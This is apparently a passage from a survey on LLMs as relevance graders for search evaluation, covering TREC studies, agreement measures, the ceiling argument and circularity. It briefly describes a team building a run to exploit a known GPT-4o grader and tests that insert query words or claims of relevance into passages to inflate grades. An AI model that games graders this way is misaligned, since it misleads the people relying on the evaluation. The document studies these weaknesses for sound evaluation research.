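An average over a collection can hide kinds of query on which a grader does badly. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, looked for these in the labels that four models, including GPT-4o, gave to Deep Learning 2019 and 2020. They converted each query-document pair into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar vectors into clusters. The documents for one query could fall into several clusters.

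They then measured agreement between each model and the assessors within each cluster. They counted a query as prone to bias if, for at least two models, agreement varied greatly between its clusters. The main threshold was a difference of 0.5 between the highest and lowest agreement scores.

Kappa is unstable in clusters where nearly all the documents have the same label, so they used Gwet's AC1. This replaces kappa's chance agreement with 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two labellers' shares of "relevant" labels. In the earlier example with 60 relevant pairs among 2,000, raw agreement was 0.72 and kappa was 0.10. Since q is about 0.17 in that example, chance agreement is 0.28 and AC1 is 0.61, even though only 8% of the model's "relevant" labels are correct. AC1 avoids the collapse in kappa, but it can make a grader look good when it assigns a rare label far too often.

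Mohtadi and Demartini read the ten most affected queries from each collection and found three recurring types:

| Type of query | Example | What the models did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions | "exons definition biology" | Rejected passages that described the thing without formally defining it |
| Policies | "Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation" | Rejected passages on covered breathing devices that the assessors had accepted |
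| Ambiguous terms | "nonconformity in earth science" | Confused the geological term with social nonconformity |

Sometimes the models applied too narrow a meaning and missed relevant passages, and sometimes they accepted passages from another field because the words matched. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were more stable than the other two models and tended to err by missing relevant passages on these queries. Models can therefore overrate relevance across a collection as a whole and still underrate it on particular queries.

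The three query types may be worth investigating, but they are not established weak points. Many Deep Learning queries ask for definitions, so a list of twenty would include some even if models handled them as well as any others. Small clusters also produce extreme agreement scores by chance, and a query whose documents are spread over more clusters is more likely to show a wide range of scores. A team could check the pattern by sorting its queries into types before looking at the labels, then comparing error rates between the types.

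### Finding each error in a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix for the whole sample shows whether the model generally overrates relevance or is too strict, but most other errors appear only when the team splits the sample or changes the input.

| Error | Pattern in the confusion matrix | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrating | More pairs where the model's grade is above the human's than below it | Compare error rates separately for each human grade, then weight them to match the pool |
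| Strictness | More pairs where the model's grade is below the human's | The same |
| Response to query words | Too many pairs with a human 0 and a model 1 or higher, mostly where the passage repeats the query | Insert the query into passages with a label of 0, and an unrelated query as a control |
| Acceptance of claimed relevance | The same cells, but only for passages that make the claim | Add the claim to passages with a label of 0 |
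| Effect of length | Different error rates for short and long documents | Shorten and expand the same documents, and have people check the meaning |
| Overconfidence | Similar error rates in separate matrices for high-confidence and low-confidence labels | Compare the model's stated probabilities with how often its labels are right |
| Order effects | Often none, because the errors can go in both directions | Grade the same documents again in a different order |
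| Weakness on a type of query | Often none, because one type's errors can offset another's | Make a separate matrix for each type |

The table of Llama-3-8B's labels for 4,412 pairs is an example of the first row. The model graded 48% of the pairs higher than the assessor did and 13% lower. It gave a 1 or higher to 61% of the passages that assessors graded 0.

The tests that alter the input need no new human labels if the team starts from passages that people have already judged irrelevant. However, the team must test enough passages to detect an error. If none of 50 altered passages gets a higher label, the alteration could still raise the labels of up to about 6% of such passages, at 95% confidence.

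## What machine labels do to the ranking of search systems

A team that only wants to compare search systems can tolerate many wrong labels if the better system still gets the higher score. That depends on how many labels are wrong and which systems benefit from the mistakes.

### The same errors, two different winners

Suppose systems A and B each return ten passages for each of ten queries, with no passages in common. Human assessors find 60 of A's 100 passages relevant and 40 of B's. An LLM grader misses 10% of the relevant passages and wrongly accepts 30 of the 100 irrelevant ones. The grader may make those 30 mistakes at the same rate for both systems, or mostly for B.

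| System | Relevant, human labels | Relevant, machine labels, same error rate for both | Relevant, machine labels, most errors on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 54 + 12 = 66 | 54 + 4 = 58 |
| B | 40 | 36 + 18 = 54 | 36 + 26 = 62 |

The grader gets 40 of the 200 labels wrong in both cases, with the same confusion matrix and a kappa of 0.60, but A wins in one case and B in the other.

If the grader accepts a share t of relevant passages and a share f of irrelevant ones, a system with true precision p has a measured precision of f + (t − f)p. The better system therefore scores higher as long as t is greater than f and both are the same for every system. But the measured gap shrinks, here from 20 points to 12, which makes similar systems harder to tell apart.

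Machine labels can agree poorly with human labels and still produce a similar ranking of systems. In the 2023 pilot by Faggioli and colleagues, GPT-3.5's labels on Deep Learning 2021 had a kappa of 0.26 with the human labels, but the rankings of runs from the two sets of labels had a tau of 0.86.

The values in the last column could arise if B ranks its results with a language model that makes the same mistakes as the grader. A team can't detect this from kappa on the whole pool and would have to compare error rates separately for the passages that each kind of system retrieves.

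### The TREC 2024 study

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) tested machine labels during the TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs for 301 queries. The organisers took the queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so GPT-4o is very unlikely to have seen relevance labels for them in training.

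GPT-4o labelled the pools for all 301 queries with UMBRELA's prompt. NIST assessors worked on three separate sets of queries. For 27 queries, they judged the whole pool without machine help. For 29, they saw only the passages that UMBRELA had not labelled 0. For another 30, they saw the same selection along with UMBRELA's labels, which they could change. The table shows Kendall's tau between the rankings of runs by UMBRELA's labels and by the assessors' labels for the same queries. Each cell gives tau for scores averaged over all the queries, then the average of the taus computed for each query.

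| How the assessors worked | nDCG@20 | nDCG@100 | Recall@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without machine help | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.93 / 0.83 |
| On filtered pools | 0.89 / 0.62 | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.93 / 0.87 |
| Correcting UMBRELA's labels | 0.87 / 0.72 | 0.94 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.88 |

A tau of 0.89 means that the two sets of labels put between 5 and 6 of every 100 pairs of runs in a different order. Agreement between two groups of human assessors is close to this on other collections, although the study had no second group to compare with. The rankings often differ a lot on a single query, but averaging over queries removes much of the difference. Tau for nDCG@20 averaged 0.77 across random samples of nine of the 27 queries.

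The labels that produced the good rankings were clearly too high. The unaided assessors gave a grade of 1 or more to an average of 157 passages per query, while UMBRELA gave one to an average of 225. Of the passages that UMBRELA graded 3, the assessors graded 384 a 2 and only 263 a 3.

Some of the disagreements are debatable. For a query about the changes Marius made in Rome, UMBRELA gave a 3 to a passage of clues that describes Marius without naming him, while the assessor gave it a 0. Upadhyay and colleagues think that UMBRELA often draws inferences that people would consider unwarranted, but they accept that this one was correct.

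They conclude that machine labels can replace human ones for ranking runs in TREC-style evaluations, and that having people review machine labels brings no obvious benefit. The second conclusion is weaker. Rankings from filtered and corrected labels correlated no better than UMBRELA's with the ranking from unaided assessors. But UMBRELA's labels covered the same 27 queries as the unaided assessors' labels, while the reviewed labels covered other queries. Changing the queries reorders systems even if every label is perfect, which put the reviewed labels at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would apply all the methods to the same queries.

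Agreement on single queries was highest where the assessors could see UMBRELA's labels. Those labels could have anchored their judgments, so the higher agreement isn't evidence that the corrected labels are better. Filtering saved work by making the pools about 40% smaller.

### Measures that are more sensitive to wrong labels

*NormasTCU* tested whether the choice of measure matters, using 15 search systems, nDCG@10 and three other measures. Precision at 10 is the share of the top ten documents that are relevant, and recall at 10 is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top ten. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the position of the first relevant document.

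The researchers ranked the systems using the labels of six graders (three models, each with and without a rationale) and using each auditor's labels alone. The table shows the tau between each of these rankings and the ranking from the auditors' combined grades.

| Measure | Six LLM graders | Two auditors who judged almost every pair | Two auditors who left about 90 pairs unjudged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
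| nDCG@10 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.92 and 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.54 |
| MRR | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.85 and 0.92 | 0.77 and 0.79 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.85 and 0.90 | 0.67 and 0.86 |
| Recall at 10 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.89 and 0.92 | 0.16 and 0.30 |

For nDCG@10 and MRR, tau was at least 0.90 in eight of the twelve cases, but it never reached 0.90 for precision or recall. Overrating probably explains part of the difference. Precision and recall treat a partially relevant document as fully relevant, so a model that turns a 0 into a 1 adds a relevant document to the count, whereas in nDCG a 1 counts only half as much as a 2.

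These queries also have only about 6.5 relevant documents each, so one wrong label changes recall considerably. The TREC 2024 study, where tau for recall was 0.93, measured recall over the top 100 passages and used queries with many more relevant passages.

*NormasTCU* suggests using machine labels when a team can afford only one human annotator, because the models' rankings were often closer to the reference than a single auditor's. But the auditors who did worst had skipped many pairs, which then counted as irrelevant. The two who judged almost every pair matched or beat the best model on nDCG@10 and recall, although they had an advantage because their own grades are part of the reference.

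The high taus are less certain than they look, because eight of the 15 systems are variants of the same word-matching method and most confidence intervals extend below 0.90. More accurate labels didn't guarantee a better ranking. DeepSeek overrated least, but its taus for MRR were the lowest of the three models.

### The best systems and significance tests

Researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. A tau over all the runs is a poor measure of this, since many of its pairs match a strong system with a weak one. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) recomputed tau for the runs that ranked highest by human labels in the TREC 2024 study. It was about 0.85 for the top 60, 0.51 for the top 20 and 0.56 for the top 15. The best run by machine labels was fifth by human labels, and the best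 run by human labels was sixth by machine labels.

Some fall in tau is unavoidable because the best systems have similar scores, and 27 queries may be too few to separate them reliably, even with human labels. Without a second set of human labels, it is unclear whether two assessors would agree on the top 20 any better. The result is still a good reason not to name a winner from UMBRELA's labels.

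Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, examined the top of the system ranking in five years of the Deep Learning track. They compared the official ranking with one based on queries that NIST had left unjudged and GPT-4 had labelled. They used two measures of agreement. Top-weighted tau penalises mistakes near the top more heavily. Rank-biased overlap runs from 0 to 1, and they set it to depend mostly on the first three or four runs. The table shows the results for nDCG.

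| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tau | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Top-weighted tau | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The leading runs were nearly the same in 2019 and 2021 but quite different in 2020 and 2022. Agreement was lower for average precision, with a top-weighted tau of 0.49 to 0.72. Some runs moved by more than 40 places, which can happen even when the overall tau is high.

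Otero and colleagues also tested whether machine labels lead to the same conclusions about statistical significance as human labels. When the human labels showed a significant difference in nDCG between two systems, the machine labels did too in 92% to 98% of cases. But the machine labels also showed a significant difference for 54% to 94% of the pairs that did not differ significantly by human labels. GPT-4 had labelled far more queries than the assessors, which makes small differences easier to detect. With equal numbers of queries, the rate of apparent false alarms fell to between 36% and 67%.

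The experiment can't show how much of this comes from the labels, because the human and machine labels covered different queries. Suppose two systems really differ, and a test on 43 queries detects the difference 60% of the time. If the test on the first 43 queries misses it, a test on another 43 with perfect labels will still detect it 60% of the time, and this method would count each such detection as a false positive. Splitting the human-labelled queries in half and comparing the halves would show how many such cases to expect. The difference in queries could also explain some of the changes in rank.

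### The ceiling argument

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, objects to machine labels on principle. Soboroff is also a co-author of the TREC 2024 study. The argument has four steps:

1. A search system predicts which documents are relevant, and so does anyone who labels them. Retrieval and labelling are the same task.
2. Measures such as nDCG give the highest possible score to a ranking that follows the labels exactly, so no system can score higher than the labeller's own ranking.
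3. A system that is better than the labeller must disagree with some of the labels, and it loses points wherever it does.
4. If a language model supplies the labels, that model is the ceiling on measured performance, and a better model will look worse.

Good systems had lost out in the same way in a 2001 experiment by Soboroff, who labelled documents from TREC pools as relevant at random. The best systems looked like the worst ones. A later explanation was that random labels favour popular documents, meaning those that many systems retrieve. In TREC-8, an average of 11 systems retrieved each relevant document in the pool, compared with three for each irrelevant one. The best systems do well partly by finding documents that others miss, and they get no credit for this under random labels.

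Soboroff acknowledges that human labels also limit the performance an evaluation can measure. But developers can build the labelling model into their search system, which they can't do with a NIST assessor.

The ceiling changes the order of systems only if some of them resemble the grader. The grader in the example above misses 10% of relevant passages, so a perfect system that returns only relevant ones would have a measured precision of 90%. A system that copied the grader, returning only passages it accepts, would score 100% and rank above the perfect system, although only 90 of the 120 accepted passages, or 75%, are relevant. The perfect system would still rank well above A and B when the grader's error rates are the same for both.

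The prediction that each new model will look worse than the last is therefore too strong. In a partial test, Balog, Metzler and Qin (*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, 2025) used the older Gemini 1 Pro to label results from several rankers. In both years of data, it gave its highest score to the ranker built on the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash, though that score may have been helped by the two models belonging to the same family.

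Soboroff allows machine labels when the labeller has more information about relevance than the systems under test, for example because people have already judged some documents for the same queries. LARA and the learned criteria of Otero and Parapar both meet this condition. Soboroff also thinks machine labels may be useful as noisy training data, and that a model could help catch assessors' mistakes.

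### Circularity

A language model that can grade passages can also rank them, so a developer who knows the grader can run it on the candidate passages and put those with the highest grades first. Clarke and Dietz describe a TREC 2024 run that a team designed to exploit this. The team pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs, then had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, using prompts other than UMBRELA's. The run came fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the human labels.

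The same team got a better result with a similar method in a second run, which reordered the track's baseline run by GPT-4o's grades. This moved the baseline from ninth place to fourth by the human labels and from seventh to third by UMBRELA's. Developers therefore have a good reason to use graders as rankers, and many future systems will probably resemble the grader even if nobody tries to cheat.

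Clarke and Dietz then simulated a track in which every system ranked its results by UMBRELA's labels. They reordered each submitted run by those labels and scored the results with the same labels.

| Runs compared | Tau with human labels, original runs | Tau with human labels, reordered runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Reordering raised the systems' scores under human labels too, but it inflated their scores under machine labels far more. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels and 0.68 to 0.72 with the human ones. The UMBRELA scores are so close to the maximum of 1 that they leave hardly any room to measure an improvement.

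The simulation is an extreme case, since the systems used the same labels that were later used to score them. Tau may also have fallen partly because all the runs share the same final ranker after the reordering, so they differ less and are harder to separate with any labels. The fall was small among the top 20. Clarke and Dietz also report a tau of −0.40 for the top five, but five systems form only ten pairs, seven of which were in the opposite order.

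Circularity can arise between different models if the grader and the ranker share mistakes, as in the example of A and B.

### Whether graders favour rankers built on language models

Balog and colleagues tested for this bias directly. They took the top 100 results of a word-matching search for the Deep Learning queries of 2019 and 2020 and reordered them with seven rankers built on language models. They also made six "oracle" rankings from the human labels. One was in perfect order, and the others contained deliberate mistakes, such as the best result swapped with the worst. Four Gemini models then labelled the passages with UMBRELA's prompt. The table shows nDCG@10 for some of the 2019 rankings.

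| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word-matching search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a trained ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing passages in pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle, perfect order | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle, best and worst results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

Both oracles beat every real ranker under human labels but lost to all seven language-model rankers under Gemini's labels. Tau between the human and Gemini orderings of all 14 rankings was only 0.08 for 2019 and 0.14 for 2020. Balog and colleagues call this a significant bias towards rankers built on language models.

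But the oracles are a poor stand-in for systems without language models. They follow the assessors' labels exactly, including any mistakes and unusual readings of the query, so those labels favour them just as UMBRELA's labels favour a run sorted by UMBRELA. The re-annotation by Parry and colleagues suggests that the oracles would also score lower on a second person's labels.

Without the oracles, the disagreement mostly disappears. For the word-matching search and the seven rankers, tau between the rankings from human labels and from Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels is 0.86 for 2019 and 0.79 for 2020. The word-matching search is the only real system without a language model, and both sets of labels put it 0.24 behind the Gemini ranker. A lenient grader should shrink such gaps, as in the example of A and B, so Gemini's labels may still favour the Gemini ranker somewhat even though the gap is unchanged.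 The experiment needs more real systems of different kinds to settle this.

The oracles are more useful for testing how sensitive a grader is. Every pair of oracles differs significantly under human labels, but in the 2019 data, Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels put three of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. Its labels also showed no significant difference between some real rankers that the human labels clearly separated.

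Balog and colleagues found no general preference for machine-written text. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, 1,000 from each human grade. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labelled both versions and gave the rewritten passages slightly lower grades. In a separate test, replacing the passages in the perfect oracle with rewritten ones did not change its score significantly. These results cover only one pair of models and passages that people wrote first, so they do not show how graders treat pages that a model wrote from scratch.

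### Replies from TREC and Bing

The TREC 2024 study came out after Soboroff's article and responds to it with data rather than a counterargument. UMBRELA's labels ranked 77 current runs from 19 teams much as NIST's did. This is strong evidence about systems whose developers had not designed them around the grader. Clarke and Dietz note that only a few of the 2024 systems contained anything like an LLM grader, so the result can't show what will happen once most systems do.

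Bing selects and checks its graders against people's labels, so the model is not the final standard, and the checks should catch a grader that drifts away from what people want. This answers much of Soboroff's objection, but few academic teams have searchers' labels to check against. The checks also don't remove circularity. Balog and colleagues point out that Bing retrains parts of its search engine on machine labels, so the ranker may learn the grader's mistakes. Bing's weekly human checks would reveal these mistakes only if they included enough of the results that the retrained ranker newly promotes.

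Balog and colleagues suggest using machine labels to decide which systems deserve a more expensive test with people. They also advise against using a model only to fill gaps in human labels. New systems retrieve more unjudged documents than old ones, so a lenient grader would inflate their scores more.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) lists 13 recurring ways that evaluations with language models can mislead, including circularity, overfitting to a known grader, and validating graders only on old systems. The last problem applies to much of the evidence above, since many of the runs predate the common use of language models in search.

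TREC's 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation used human assessors for 22 topics, as well as a panel of five models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the track overview, Upadhyay and colleagues report that the assessors and the panel agreed closely on the ranking of runs, with much more variation on single topics.

Their published scores show that, as in 2024, human and machine labels agree only weakly on the order of the top runs. Both sets of labels put the same two runs first and second by nDCG@30, but among the eight runs that the machine labels placed highest, tau with the human order is only 0.43. Three of the eight reversed pairs involve runs whose human scores differ by less than 0.003, so those reversals mean little. In a larger change, one run fell from fourth by human labels to eighth by machine labels.

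Another 2025 track gave its grader correct answers written by people. Participants had to predict which language models could answer a given question well. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) reports that the organisers had planned for NIST assessors to label the models' answers. Instead, NIST supplied correct answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared the models' responses with them. This partly meets Soboroff's condition that the labeller should know more than the systems it measures.

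*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for testing graders on current systems. It uses responses and official scores from three TREC 2025 tracks in which systems write long answers with citations. Graders score whole answers instead of retrieved passages. The organisers delay releasing the official rankings so that models can't memorise them. The table shows tau with the official ranking, then top-weighted tau, for two graders and a simple formula based on length and matching words.

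| Track | Formula without a language model | Llama 3.1, 70B | Qwen 2.5, 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAG, answers to complex questions | 0.26 / 0.08 | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.51 / 0.33 |
| RAGTIME, reports, scored by facts covered | 0.38 / 0.15 | 0.69 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.44 |
| DRAGUN, help with judging a news article's credibility | 0.53 / 0.27 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.36 |

These taus are far below the 0.89 in the TREC 2024 study, but the task is different and the models are older and smaller than the best available. For RAG and RAGTIME, the graders used UMBRELA's prompt, which was written for passages, while the official scores depend on which facts an answer contains. On DRAGUN, the formula without a language model had a higher tau than either grader, although both graders were better near the top of the ranking.

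The highest taus, for RAGTIME, should be interpreted with particular caution because a newer Llama model helped to produce that track's official scores. Farzi and colleagues suggest that this is why the Llama grader did slightly better than Qwen on RAGTIME, although Qwen was ahead on the other two tracks. The benchmark is the basis for a 2026 TREC track, where graders will be used on new topics and new systems before anyone has published human labels for them.
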